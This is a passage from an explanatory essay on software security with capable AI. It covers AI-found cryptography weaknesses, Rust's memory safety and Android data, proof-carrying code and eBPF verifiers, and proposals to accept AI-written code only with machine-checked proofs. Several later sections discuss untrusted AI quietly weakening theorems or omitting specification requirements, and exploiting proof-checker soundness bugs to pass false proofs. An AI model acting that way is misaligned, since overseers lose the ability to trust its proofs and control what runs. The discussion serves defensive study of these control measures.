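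On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, which involve grids of points in many dimensions. These problems form the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards designed to resist quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a quantum attack on the standards and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

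CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains the attack, which matters mainly for how security grows with n, the size of the structured blocks inside the scheme. If the number of operations an attack needs grows like 2^n, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises it from 2^256 to 2^512. If it grows like n^(log₂ n), the same change raises it only from 2^64 to 2^81. The new attack has the slower growth but starts from a much higher number. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, it would take well over 2^1000 quantum operations, far more than older attacks that are themselves impractical. The assessment expects improvements soon but leaves open whether they will ever make the standards easier to break.

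CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how quickly a basic kind of logic puzzle gets harder as it grows. So AI has already shown that one widely used hardness assumption was false.

The least understood findings became public in December. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on December 2, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's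 quantum-resistant standards, and are not an immediate threat. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected schemes or said whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely.

| Scheme | What AI achieved in 2026 | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
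| HAWK (proposed signature standard) | Cut the cost of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38 | Versions with larger keys, though weaker than thought |
| AES-128 (10 rounds of scrambling) | Made an attack on 7 rounds 200 to 800 times faster, though it still needs 2^105 chosen messages | The full cipher |
| LEA (24 rounds) | Recovered keys for 13 rounds in under an hour on a desktop computer | The full cipher |
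| Serpent-128 (32 rounds) | Found a practical attack on 6 rounds | The full cipher |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Found a quantum attack that needs far more than 2^1000 operations | Both standards, in practice |
| Unstructured lattices | Found no better attack and strengthened the supporting theory | All mainstream schemes |
| Unnamed schemes in current use | Found mathematical weaknesses | Not public |

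The table mostly fits Green's expectation. Attacks on AES barely improved, while the most serious published results concern public-key schemes. LEA, a cipher for small devices, is a partial exception. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages, and the new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages.

Outsiders cannot easily judge the unnamed weaknesses, but the companies' plans suggest the weaknesses are serious. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to quantum-resistant cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

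If an assumption is broken, defenders can switch to a scheme that relies on a different one. CIRG recommends systems that make such switches easy, and hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them. But a switch protects only future messages. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, says adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

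The proof about the copying routine would survive any of these discoveries, because it doesn't assume that any problem is hard. But many verified systems rely on cryptography. Suppose someone has proved that a server installs an update only if it carries a valid signature from the manufacturer. An attacker who learns to forge signatures can send the server malicious software, and the server will install it, as its specification requires.

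## How much do memory-safe languages take away from attackers?

Most programmers never write a formal proof, but many get a narrow one every time they compile a program. A memory-safe language guarantees that ordinary code never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. This rules out the overflow in the copying routine, along with related flaws that long made up most of the serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs. (C++ extends C and leaves the same limits to the programmer.)

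### How a language enforces memory safety

The simplest safeguard is a bounds check that the language adds automatically. In Java, Python or Rust, code that writes to position i of a buffer first compares i with the buffer's length. Suppose the copying routine were written in one of these languages and its author forgot to limit n. A stranger who announced 40 bytes would fill the 16 positions, and the next write would stop the program with an error. The stranger could crash the server this way but not take it over.

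Bounds checks don't prevent another common fault, the use-after-free. A program gives a piece of memory back to the system but keeps its address. The system reuses that memory, perhaps for data from a stranger, and the program then reads it as if nothing had changed. Java and Python prevent this with a garbage collector, which frees memory only when the program can no longer reach it. The collector takes extra memory and processor time and can pause the program at awkward moments, which is one reason operating system and browser developers kept using C and C++.

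Rust, which reached version 1.0 in 2015, gives the same protection without a collector. Its compiler enforces three rules, known as ownership and borrowing:

- Every value has one owner. When the owner goes away, the program frees the value's memory.
- Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but no reference may outlast the value.
- Either any number of references can read the value or a single one can change it, never both at once.

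The compiler rejects this program:

```rust
let mut queue = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &queue[0];
queue.push(40);
println!("{first}");
```

Here `first` refers to the first number in a list, and `push` adds a number at the end. If the list has no room left, `push` moves it to a larger stretch of memory and frees the old memory. The last line would then read freed memory. The third rule forbids this, because `push` changes the list while `first` is still borrowing it. The program compiles if the last two lines are swapped. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program in either order.

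When the Rust compiler accepts a program, it has in effect checked a small proof that the program follows the memory-safety rules on every run, whatever the input. Programmers supply the proof through the types and references in their ordinary code, and the compiler checks it without AI.

The compiler also rejects some harmless programs. In the example, `push` would do no damage if the list had spare room. Rice's theorem implies that the compiler can't classify every program correctly, and Oxide (2026) argues that it should err toward rejecting too much.

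Using a memory-safe language does not seem to slow programmers down. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compared code changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers on Android, Google's phone operating system. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes and spent 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, developers had to undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Google did not assign languages to projects at random, so part of the difference may come from the projects.

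### The 70% figure and the Android data

The often-quoted figure that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory-safety flaws comes from large C and C++ codebases and doesn't apply to software in general. It goes back to February 2019, when the Microsoft engineer Matt Miller told a security conference that such flaws had made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company fixed each year for over a decade. In 2020, Google's Chromium browser project reported a similar share among its serious security bugs. In MITRE's 2025 ranking of software weaknesses, which isn't limited to C and C++, cross-site scripting, SQL injection and missing authorisation all rank above writing outside a buffer.

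Android offers the best long-term evidence of what happens when developers switch to memory-safe languages. Its team began to favour them for new code around 2019. In 2019, memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities, according to Google (2024). The share was 24% in 2024, and Vander Stoep reports that it fell below 20% in 2025.

The number of memory-safety flaws fell along with their share, so the falling share wasn't just a result of other flaws becoming more common. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024. Together with the percentages, these counts imply that all other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114. Android's growth over those years may explain the rise, but a safe language clearly did not eliminate the other flaws.

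Android is a single product without a control group, and Google was also improving its testing and its defences for old code. Comparing Rust with C and C++ inside Android better isolates the effect of the language. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++.

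The one Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library. Google fixed it before release, and Android's memory allocator had already made it unexploitable by placing inaccessible regions around large blocks of memory.

One flaw is a small sample, but luck can't explain a gap this wide. If the true density were 1 flaw per million lines, Google would have had about a 4% chance of finding one flaw or none. A stronger objection is that researchers have had decades to search the C code and only a few years to search the Rust. But even if they have found only a tenth of the Rust flaws, Rust's density would still be 500 times lower than C's.

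### Why new code matters most

Android's numbers fell while most of its code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities have a half-life. Most of them are in new or recently changed code, because people find and fix the flaws in older code over time. If the average flaw lasts L years, the fraction left after t years is

e^(−t/L).

Google's data suggest an L of about 2.5 years, which would make new code 7.4 times as flawed as five-year-old code. A 2022 study of open-source projects gives a factor of 3.4.

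Suppose a program has gained a million lines of C every year for ten years, and each new million brings 100 flaws. With L = 2.5, about 245 flaws remain. The developers now write all new code in Rust, at the same pace, and change the existing C only to repair it. Five years later, the program has 15 million lines and two-thirds are still C, but only about 33 of the flaws remain, a drop of 86%. If the developers had instead rewritten the oldest half of the C, they would have removed only about 29 of the 245.

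AI weakens this argument, because the half-life is calculated from flaws that somebody eventually found. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, only one flaw in 600 should survive for 16 years, as the FFmpeg flaw did. The number of flaws that people and fuzzers cannot find may hardly fall over time, so old C code may be much less safe against AI than its record suggests.

### Unsafe blocks and foreign code

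Some necessary code cannot pass the Rust compiler's checks. A driver, for instance, has to write to memory addresses fixed by the hardware. Programmers can put such code in a block marked with the keyword `unsafe`, which allows a few extra operations, such as accessing memory through an address that the compiler doesn't track. The compiler still applies its usual checks to everything else in the block, but the programmer must ensure that the extra operations are correct.

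Kobzol (2026) says in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that nearly all memory errors in Rust require the `unsafe` keyword. Unsafe blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines. If they had as many flaws per line as C code, they would contain about 200, but Google found only one. One likely reason is that the keyword shows reviewers which code to check.

Rust programs also call code in other languages, which the Rust compiler cannot check. These calls can cause undefined behaviour, after which the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does. Memory errors are the main example. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) found such bugs in 37 libraries. Three of the bugs were in libraries with more than 10,000 downloads a day.

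Nearly every Rust program also relies on the standard library, which supplies basic parts such as lists and file access. Of its roughly 34,000 functions, about 7,500 are unsafe and another 3,000 use unsafe code internally. In November 2026, Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reported that Microsoft's FORGE Lab had found several memory-safety bugs there with Hyenas, an AI system that scans for vulnerabilities. Some of them let a program with no unsafe code of its own trigger undefined behaviour. Bae sorts the bugs by what the unsafe code wrongly trusted:

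- Other code not to panic. A panic is Rust's emergency stop, for example after a failed bounds check. If one happens while a routine is halfway through rearranging a list, the clean-up code might free the same item twice.
- Code supplied by the library's user to be correct. A user's routine might announce ten items and deliver twelve, which would overflow a buffer with room for ten.
- The underlying system. Library code might ask the operating system for data and accept the length it reports without checking it.

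Bae still thinks Rust's high standard is worth keeping. Under that standard, a Rust library is at fault if any program without unsafe code can make it misuse memory, however strange the program, whereas the developers of a C library can simply tell users in the manual not to write such a program. Kobzol therefore warns against comparing raw counts of reported vulnerabilities in the two languages.

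### The contest to verify the standard library

Proofs can fill the gaps the compiler leaves. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, launched a contest with cash rewards for proving parts of the standard library free of undefined behaviour. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, by Cook, Delmas and colleagues, describes the results up to March 2026.

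Contestants used four tools. Most proofs came from Kani, which runs a function on symbols that stand for every possible input and explores every path through it. ESBMC works similarly. Flux checks numerical limits that programmers attach to types, and VeriFast tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory. A VeriFast proof covers 19 functions of the library's linked list and holds for lists of any length.

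Over fifteen months, people wrote 725 Kani proof set-ups by hand, but progress had levelled off by October 2025. The organisers then built Autoharness, which generates the set-ups automatically. It produced 16,748 of them, and Kani verified 11,970, about 35% of all functions in the library. For 989 functions, or 3%, the proofs also cover a contract, which states precisely what a function requires from its callers and what it guarantees in return.

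AI had almost no part in this. The organisers tried using language models to turn programmers' safety comments into contracts, but people had to review every one.

The contest uncovered no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, which Cook and colleagues credit to the library's thorough testing. Eight months after the end of their data, FORGE Lab found several. The proofs may still be correct, because they left out many functions and some kinds of error. Autoharness skipped 17,207 functions, most of them generic, which means they work with whatever types the user supplies. Generic functions are the most likely to run a user's faulty code, as in Bae's first two patterns. Kani also doesn't check for data races, in which two parts of a program change the same memory at once, or for violations of Rust's detailed rules about overlapping references.

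### Bugs in the compiler

The Rust compiler acts as a proof checker, so a bug in it can make it accept a false proof. Owen (2026), in *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*, describes a bug reported in October that let safe code read freed memory.

In December, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) presented a search for flaws that ordinary tools rarely detect. In one test, the company asked its model Claude to prove that safe Rust never confuses one type of data with another. Each point where the proof failed suggested a bug. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found several dozen bugs, including one that had let the compiler accept a five-line program that reads freed memory since 2019. About 178 similar issues were open.

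These bugs pose little risk to a server whose own programmers wrote its code. A stranger who sends it messages can exploit such a bug only if the server already contains the unusual code pattern that triggers it, and the Rust project says that exploiting the 11-year-old bug takes deliberately malicious code. The danger is greater for anyone who runs Rust code from a stranger or an untrusted AI and trusts it because the compiler accepted it.

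### Which flaws remain

A program can handle memory correctly and still do the wrong thing. Kobzol's example is an administrator's page that doesn't check whether the visitor is an administrator. SQL injection also works in memory-safe languages, because a program can store the attacker's text safely in memory and still pass it to the database as part of a command. WordPress is written mostly in PHP, which checks memory accesses automatically, but GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra still found a way to run commands on its servers.

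Denial-of-service attacks also remain possible. A failed bounds check stops the program, so an attacker who can trigger one repeatedly can keep a server offline. *Does Safe == Secure?*, a study of vulnerabilities in safe Rust, found a growing number of denial-of-service and cryptographic failures caused by misused libraries and settings.

Other flaws depend on timing. corrode, a Rust consultancy, describes an audit of Rust programs in which the largest group of bugs followed the same pattern. After a program checks a file path but before it acts on it, an attacker replaces part of the path with a link to another file, and the program changes or deletes that file instead. Because of these bugs, the 2026 long-term release of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, kept the older GNU commands for copying, moving and deleting files.

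AI is getting better at finding such flaws. Faisal reports that Anthropic tested Claude on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed. Claude rediscovered 11 by reviewing the code. When the testers told it which rules the code should obey, it exposed all 21 by trying to prove that the code obeyed them.

Programmers can get the compiler to enforce some of these rules. A database library can use one type for commands and another for text from users, and run only the first. Google says this approach has worked against cross-site scripting. Similarly, every function that changes settings could require a value of type `Admin`, which only the login code can create. The compiler would then reject a page that omits the check, although it couldn't determine who should be an administrator.

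The model from the patching section gives a rough estimate of how much a memory-safe language helps. In that example, the software had 100 flaws, the defender found 95% of them and the attacker found half, so the attacker had a 92% chance of holding a usable flaw. If 70 of the 100 are memory-safety flaws and a safe language removes them all, the chance falls to 53%. To match that in the old language, the defender would have to find 98.5% of the flaws. The real benefit is probably larger because, according to Google, memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe than others and easier to reach over a network.

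### Protecting old C code

Billions of lines of C and C++ will stay in use for years. Their owners can prove properties of the compiled machine code, add protection in hardware, or translate the code into a memory-safe language.

An ordinary pointer is just a memory address. In CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, a pointer also carries the limits of the region it may reach and a hidden bit that is cleared if anyone tampers with the pointer. In the copying routine, the pointer to the buffer would carry its 16-byte limit, so the processor would stop the program at the 17th byte. Microsoft's security team estimated in 2020 that CHERI, together with other defences, would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. But CHERI needs new processors, and owners have to recompile their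 programs and sometimes change them.

Memory tagging is a cheaper but weaker defense. The processor gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 tags and stores the same tag in the pointer to that block. If the two differ when the program uses the pointer, the program stops. A stray pointer still has about a one-in-16 chance of matching. An attacker who tried once on each of 1,600 phones would get past the check on about 100 and crash a program on the other 1,500, and those crashes might well alert defenders. An attacker who can learn the tags, for example through a side channel, doesn't need to guess.

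Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, which arrived with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, combines memory tagging with allocators that separate different types of data and with measures to keep the tags secret. A capable AI could still help an attacker by finding flaws that never cross a tag boundary, such as an overflow from one field of a record into the next.

Translating C into Rust removes the flaws instead of catching them at run time. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* lists a programme for this called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). Translating line by line is easy but mostly produces unsafe Rust, because C code leaves out facts that Rust needs. In the copying routine, `src` is a bare address, and nothing in the routine shows the message's actual length. A good translator has to find that length elsewhere in the program and pass it along, which takes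 some understanding of the code.

| Protection | What the owner needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CHERI | New processors, recompiled programs | Crashes, and errors within a pointer's limits |
| Memory tagging | A processor and allocator that support it | Crashes, lucky guesses, leaked tags |
| Memory Integrity Enforcement | A recent Apple device | Crashes, and errors within a tagged block |
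| Translation to Rust | A capable translator, then tests or proofs | Changed behaviour, leftover unsafe code |

Translation is the only one of these where a more capable AI directly helps the defender. If the translation contains no unsafe code, the compiler can confirm that it is memory-safe, barring compiler bugs and unsafe code in the libraries. The compiler can't check that the new program does the same job as the old one, so it would accept a translation that dropped the password check.

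## How does proof-carrying code let a weak machine trust a strong one's program?

The Rust compiler's guarantee helps people who compile the source code themselves, but most software arrives as machine code, which no longer contains the types and references that the compiler checked. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed sending machine code together with a proof that it is safe, a package called proof-carrying code. The receiver checks the proof once and then runs the code at full speed, without trusting the sender or the compiler.

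They had in mind programs that users install inside an operating-system kernel, the part of the system with full control of the machine. A memory error there can give an attacker the same control.

### One program, four steps

In Necula and Lee's example, a kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user. Each entry has an 8-byte tag and an 8-byte data word, which the user may change only if the tag isn't zero. Users can install code to work on their entry. When the kernel runs this code, the processor's register r0 holds the entry's address, a.

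The receiver, in this case the kernel, starts by publishing a safety policy. It allows the following and forbids every other memory access:

> readable(a), readable(a + 8), and if memory[a] ≠ 0, then writable(a + 8).

A user now writes a program that adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it:

```
1  r1 = r0 + 8            (address of the data word)
2  r0 = memory[r0 + 8]    (the data)
3  r2 = memory[r1 - 8]    (the tag)
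4  r0 = r0 + 1
5  if r2 = 0, go to line 7
6  memory[r1] = r0
7  return
```

The code is deliberately awkward. It overwrites r0 early and finds the tag by going forward 8 bytes and then back, as heavily optimised code might.

In the second step, a program called a verification-condition generator turns the code into a logical formula that holds only if the code obeys the policy. It works backwards from the last line, adding a condition at each memory access and substituting the new value into the formula wherever a line changes a register.

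| Line reached | Formula so far |
|---|---|
| 7 | (nothing required) |
| 6 | writable(r1) |
| 5 | if r2 ≠ 0, then writable(r1) |
| 4 | unchanged, because the formula doesn't mention r0 |
| 3 | readable(r1 − 8), and if memory[r1 − 8] ≠ 0, then writable(r1) |
| 2 | the same, and readable(r0 + 8) |
| 1 | readable(a + 8), readable(a + 8 − 8), and if memory[a + 8 − 8] ≠ 0, then writable(a + 8) |

The producer then must prove that the policy implies the formula in the bottom row. The proof needs one fact, that a + 8 − 8 = a. With that simplification, every condition in the formula also appears in the policy. Because 64-bit numbers wrap round, the fact holds only if a is a valid 64-bit number, which the full policy guarantees. Necula and Lee's theorem prover found this proof automatically.

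Finally, the receiver itself runs the generator on the code it received and checks that the proof proves the resulting formula. This took 1.4 milliseconds, and the whole package was 340 bytes.

Necula and Lee justify the method with a theorem about an imaginary processor that checks every memory access and halts at the first forbidden one. If the formula is true, the program never makes that processor halt, so it will run the same way on a real processor, which has no such checks.

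### What happens if someone tampers with the package?

Suppose an attacker intercepts the package and deletes line 5, so that the program writes to the data word even when the tag is zero. The receiver's generator now produces a formula that includes writable(a + 8) unconditionally. The old proof doesn't prove this formula, and no valid proof can, because the policy allows the write only when the tag isn't zero.

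Altering the proof doesn't help the attacker either, because the altered proof will contain an invalid step, prove a different formula, or still be a valid proof of the right one. If the attacker changes both the code and the proof so that they match, the new program obeys the policy, so the receiver is as safe as before.

However, the proof guarantees only the properties the policy specifies. If the attacker changes line 4 to add 1,000 instead of 1, the formula stays the same and the original proof still passes. A digital signature from the producer would catch this change. But a signature shows only who approved a program, and Necula and Lee point out that people can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

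The receiver also has to decide what needs proving. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) insist in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* that the sender supply only the proof, never the theorem or the axioms. A sender who could choose the theorem could attach a valid but irrelevant proof, such as one that 1 + 1 = 2, to any malicious program.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that examine each message arriving from a network and determine whether to pass it to an application. Their policy let a filter read the message and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, so it always finished. They wrote four filters by hand in machine-level code and measured them on a 175 MHz computer.

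| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.8 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.1 ms |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.4 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.7 ms |

The usual method at the time, the BSD Packet Filter, interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. The proof-carrying filters were about ten times faster. For the last filter in the table, the time saved made up for the initial proof check after 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the test network.

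Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it. When the prover couldn't finish a proof, a programmer had to add a fact about arithmetic to it. Loops were harder because someone has to find an invariant for each one. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction routine with a loop, but had to write its invariant by hand. A producer who can't find a proof can add run-time checks, which make the program easier to prove safe but slower.

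All this work falls on the producer. The receiver's proof checker was about five pages of C, and it works the same way whoever wrote the proof. In the worst case, though, a proof's length grows exponentially with the program's. A receiver can limit proof size and checking time and reject any proof that exceeds either limit.

### How much must the receiver trust?

The checker was small, but the receiver also had to trust the generator. If the generator left out a condition, the receiver could accept a valid proof of the wrong formula and run an unsafe program.

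This became a serious concern as the method grew. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003), in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, counted about 26,000 trusted lines in Necula's later checker for Java programs, 23,000 of them in the generator. The checker also relied on built-in rules about types, and other researchers had shown that one of these rules was wrong. A proof that used the faulty rule could pass every check without showing that the program was safe.

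Appel's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001) removed both the generator and the built-in rules. It starts with a mathematical description of what each processor instruction does to the registers and memory. This description includes the safety policy, so an instruction that would read a forbidden address has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The theorem is then about the machine code itself, which is a list of numbers, and the sender must prove everything else, including any rules about types.

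This reduced the trusted part to 2,668 lines. The checker accounts for 803 of them, and 1,465 describe the Sparc processor that runs the code. Appel and colleagues cite an average of one security bug per 3,000 lines in the first web browsers that ran Java. At that rate, 26,000 lines would contain about nine such bugs and 2,668 lines about one. The comparison is rough, because people who write proof checkers take unusual care, but an attacker may need only one bug. Even the small checkers inside Lean and Rocq have had soundness bugs.

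The first version's small checker required proofs about 1,000 times the size of the program. Necula had reduced his proofs to about an eighth of the size of the machine code by having the checker search for the proof, with the sender supplying only hints to guide the search. A false hint makes the search fail, so the receiver doesn't have to trust the hints. Wu and colleagues combined the two approaches. The sender first supplies a set of checking rules with a proof that they are correct, and the receiver uses those rules to check programs quickly. This added only 366 lines of trusted code.

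### Java and WebAssembly

Computers use simpler relatives of this scheme every day. A Java compiler produces bytecode, instructions for an imaginary machine, and the receiver's computer checks their types before running them. This prevents a program from using a number as a memory address, for example. Since 2006, compiled Java files have been able to include a table of the types expected wherever two paths through the program meet. The table works like a small proof, because the receiver only has to check it instead of working out the types itself.

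WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in web browsers, uses a similar check that needs only one pass through the code. The browser gives each program its own region of memory and stops the program if it tries to reach outside, because the check doesn't prove that memory accesses stay within bounds. A buffer inside that region can still overflow into the program's other data.

Both systems check less than Necula and Lee did. Java's types can't express a rule such as "writable only if the tag isn't zero". In both systems the receiver usually translates the code into machine instructions after checking it, so a bug in the translator can make a checked program unsafe. The original proof-carrying code avoids this because the proof is about the machine instructions.

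### What went wrong with eBPF's verifier

Linux has tried something more ambitious with eBPF, a descendant of the BSD Packet Filter. eBPF lets users load programs into the kernel for networking, monitoring and security. A part of the kernel called the verifier first checks each program and rejects any that it cannot establish is safe.

eBPF programs arrive without a proof, so the verifier has to work out why a program is safe as well as check it, as Fink (2026) explains in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*. It follows the possible paths through the program and tracks what values each register might hold. The kernel doesn't have to trust any outside tool, but the verifier needs complex analysis code that is hard to get right.

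Huang, Sampson and colleagues report in *SoK* that the verifier grew elevenfold from its first version to more than 22,000 lines, about the size of the generator that worried Appel. They count 46 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in it from 2024 alone.

A 2023 flaw in the verifier came from a shortcut. To save time, the verifier skips a path if it resembles one already found safe. This comparison depends on tracking which registers affect which others. In some programs, the verifier failed to record that one register's value depended on another's, so it skipped unsafe paths. An attacker could use this flaw to read and write any part of the kernel's memory.

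Huang and colleagues also report that an automatic testing system found 325 memory errors in eBPF as a whole between 2016 and their review, which they treat as failures of the verifier because it had accepted every program involved. By contrast, *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) examined kernel fixes, test reports and vulnerability records from 2016 to 2025 and found that most of the flaws were in the runtime, the kernel code that accepted programs use while they run, rather than in the verifier. A perfect verifier would therefore leave many of eBPF's flaws in place, including cases where a harmless program calls a faulty kernel function.

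The eBPF verifier was supposed to make programs from untrusted users safe to run. *Model checking the BPF verifier* notes that bugs in the verifier had let attackers gain higher privileges, so Linux now blocks ordinary users from loading eBPF programs by default. Most systems therefore accept programs only from users who already have special privileges.

One remedy is to prove parts of the verifier correct. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool that translates the verifier's C code into formulas and automatically checks whether the verifier's reasoning about register values is sound. The paper applies Agni to 16 versions of the kernel.

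Another approach is to return to Necula and Lee's division of labour. Fink's group at the Technical University of Munich has built a prototype in which an untrusted program outside the kernel finds the proof and a small checker inside the kernel confirms it. For a loop that reads through a network packet, the proof might include the invariant that the current position never passes the packet's end. The checker confirms that the invariant holds and makes every read safe, but it doesn't have to discover the invariant or run through the loop repeatedly. The prototype handles only some eBPF programs so far.

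A hybrid called BCF keeps the existing verifier and adds a proof checker. When the verifier can't determine whether an access is safe, it sends a formula to a program outside the kernel, which sends back a proof for the checker. *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, the developers' proposal for Linux, gives the checker's size as about 5,000 lines. BCF should let Linux accept more safe programs, but the kernel still relies on the old verifier, so that verifier's bugs remain a risk.

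### Should we run an AI's code only if it comes with a proof?

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring proof-carrying code for powerful AI. Computers would run an AI's code only if it came with a proof that it meets requirements set by people, and specially designed hardware would enforce this. Their central argument is that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem.

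The rule is practical only if AI can write the proofs, because few people can. Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, expects automation to make up for the shortage of specialists. VERINA, from 2025, is one of several benchmarks that test whether models can do this, and has 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model when VERINA was released wrote correct code for 61% of tasks, a sound and complete specification for 51% and a valid proof for under 4%.

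Later that year, *A benchmark for vericoding*, which Tegmark co-wrote, tested models on writing programs with proofs for more than 12,000 specifications. Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between the languages. Dafny and Verus also pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model must write more of it.

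By 2026, models were completing much longer proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof about part of a compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the post's author several months. The author guided the model in plain language but wrote none of the 7,800 lines.

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) asked an AI agent to write, without a human guide, a program that imitates a simple processor with 47 instructions. In 30 minutes it wrote 1,859 lines of verified Rocq and converted them to C++. The C++ program passed all 265 tests and did not crash on any of 98 million fuzzing inputs. Given the same time, the same agent failed to finish in Dafny, although Dafny had the highest success rate in the vericoding benchmark. Fang and Xiong think Rocq helped because it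 shows exactly what remains to be proved when an attempt fails. They made only one run with each language, so luck may explain the difference.

The proof doesn't cover the conversion to C++ or the code that handles input and output. The agent also wrote the specification, so a cautious receiver would need to read it before accepting it. For one jump instruction, the agent specified where the program should continue, which return address to store, and that every other register and all of memory must stay unchanged. Without that last requirement, an instruction that jumped correctly but corrupted other data would still have met the specification.

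An untrusted AI could leave out such a requirement by mistake or on purpose. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. In Necula and Lee's scheme, the receiver avoids this danger by writing the policy itself, and a single memory-safety policy can cover thousands of programs. Functional correctness is harder because each new program needs its own specification, and someone has to judge whether that specification is right.

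### Dickson's objections

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proofs about physical machines as well as code. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the proofs about physical machines will mostly fail. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe the world accurately. Many of the worst dangers from AI involve things nobody can describe well enough, such as how a new molecule affects the human body. Even a perfect theory would need detailed and current measurements of the people or places involved. Dickson also doubts that AI will solve these problems in time, because an AI able to do so would already be dangerous.

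Omohundro replied that engineers don't have to rule out every physical failure. They can calculate an upper limit on how likely a failure is, and design the system so that failures do little damage and are hard for attackers to cause. Bridge builders similarly plan for more weight than they expect traffic to put on the bridge. But that margin is based on long experience with loads and materials, and there is no comparable record of attacks by an AI more capable than any before it.

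Dickson's argument has much less force against proof-carrying code in its original form. Appel's proofs also depend on a description of something physical, the Sparc processor. But unlike human bodies, processors are designed to match a published description, and manufacturers discard chips that fail their tests. The match isn't perfect, since heat or radiation can flip a bit in memory, but most programs run for years without such an error affecting them.

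The owner of a machine that makes DNA to order could demand a proof that its control software never starts an order without approval from a screening program. A small checker can confirm that claim because it is about code. But a proof about the software can't establish that the screening program recognises every dangerous sequence, because that is a question about biology.

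## Can a capable AI fool the proof checker?

A proof checker lets a weak computer safely accept code from an untrusted AI, but only if the checker is correct. To get a false theorem past the checker, an AI can look for a soundness bug, an error that makes the checker accept an invalid proof. In 2026, people using AI found such bugs in Rocq, Lean's official kernel and two other Lean checkers.

### What a kernel does

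In Lean, every statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the object's type and compares it with the statement. For `in_bounds`, the proof about the sixteen-byte buffer, the kernel finds that the result is a proof of i < 16. The kernel also has to calculate, because a proof about 4 should count as a proof about 2 + 2.

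The rest of a proof assistant, including any AI connected to it, only helps build that object. Mistakes there do no harm as long as the kernel catches them, so developers try to keep the kernel small. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), Lean's designers wanted a leaner kernel partly because soundness bugs kept turning up in Rocq, whose kernel has many interacting features. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. Mario Carneiro proved in 2019 that Lean's logic is consistent, meaning it contains no contradiction. But the kernel is a C++ program, and it could implement that logic incorrectly.

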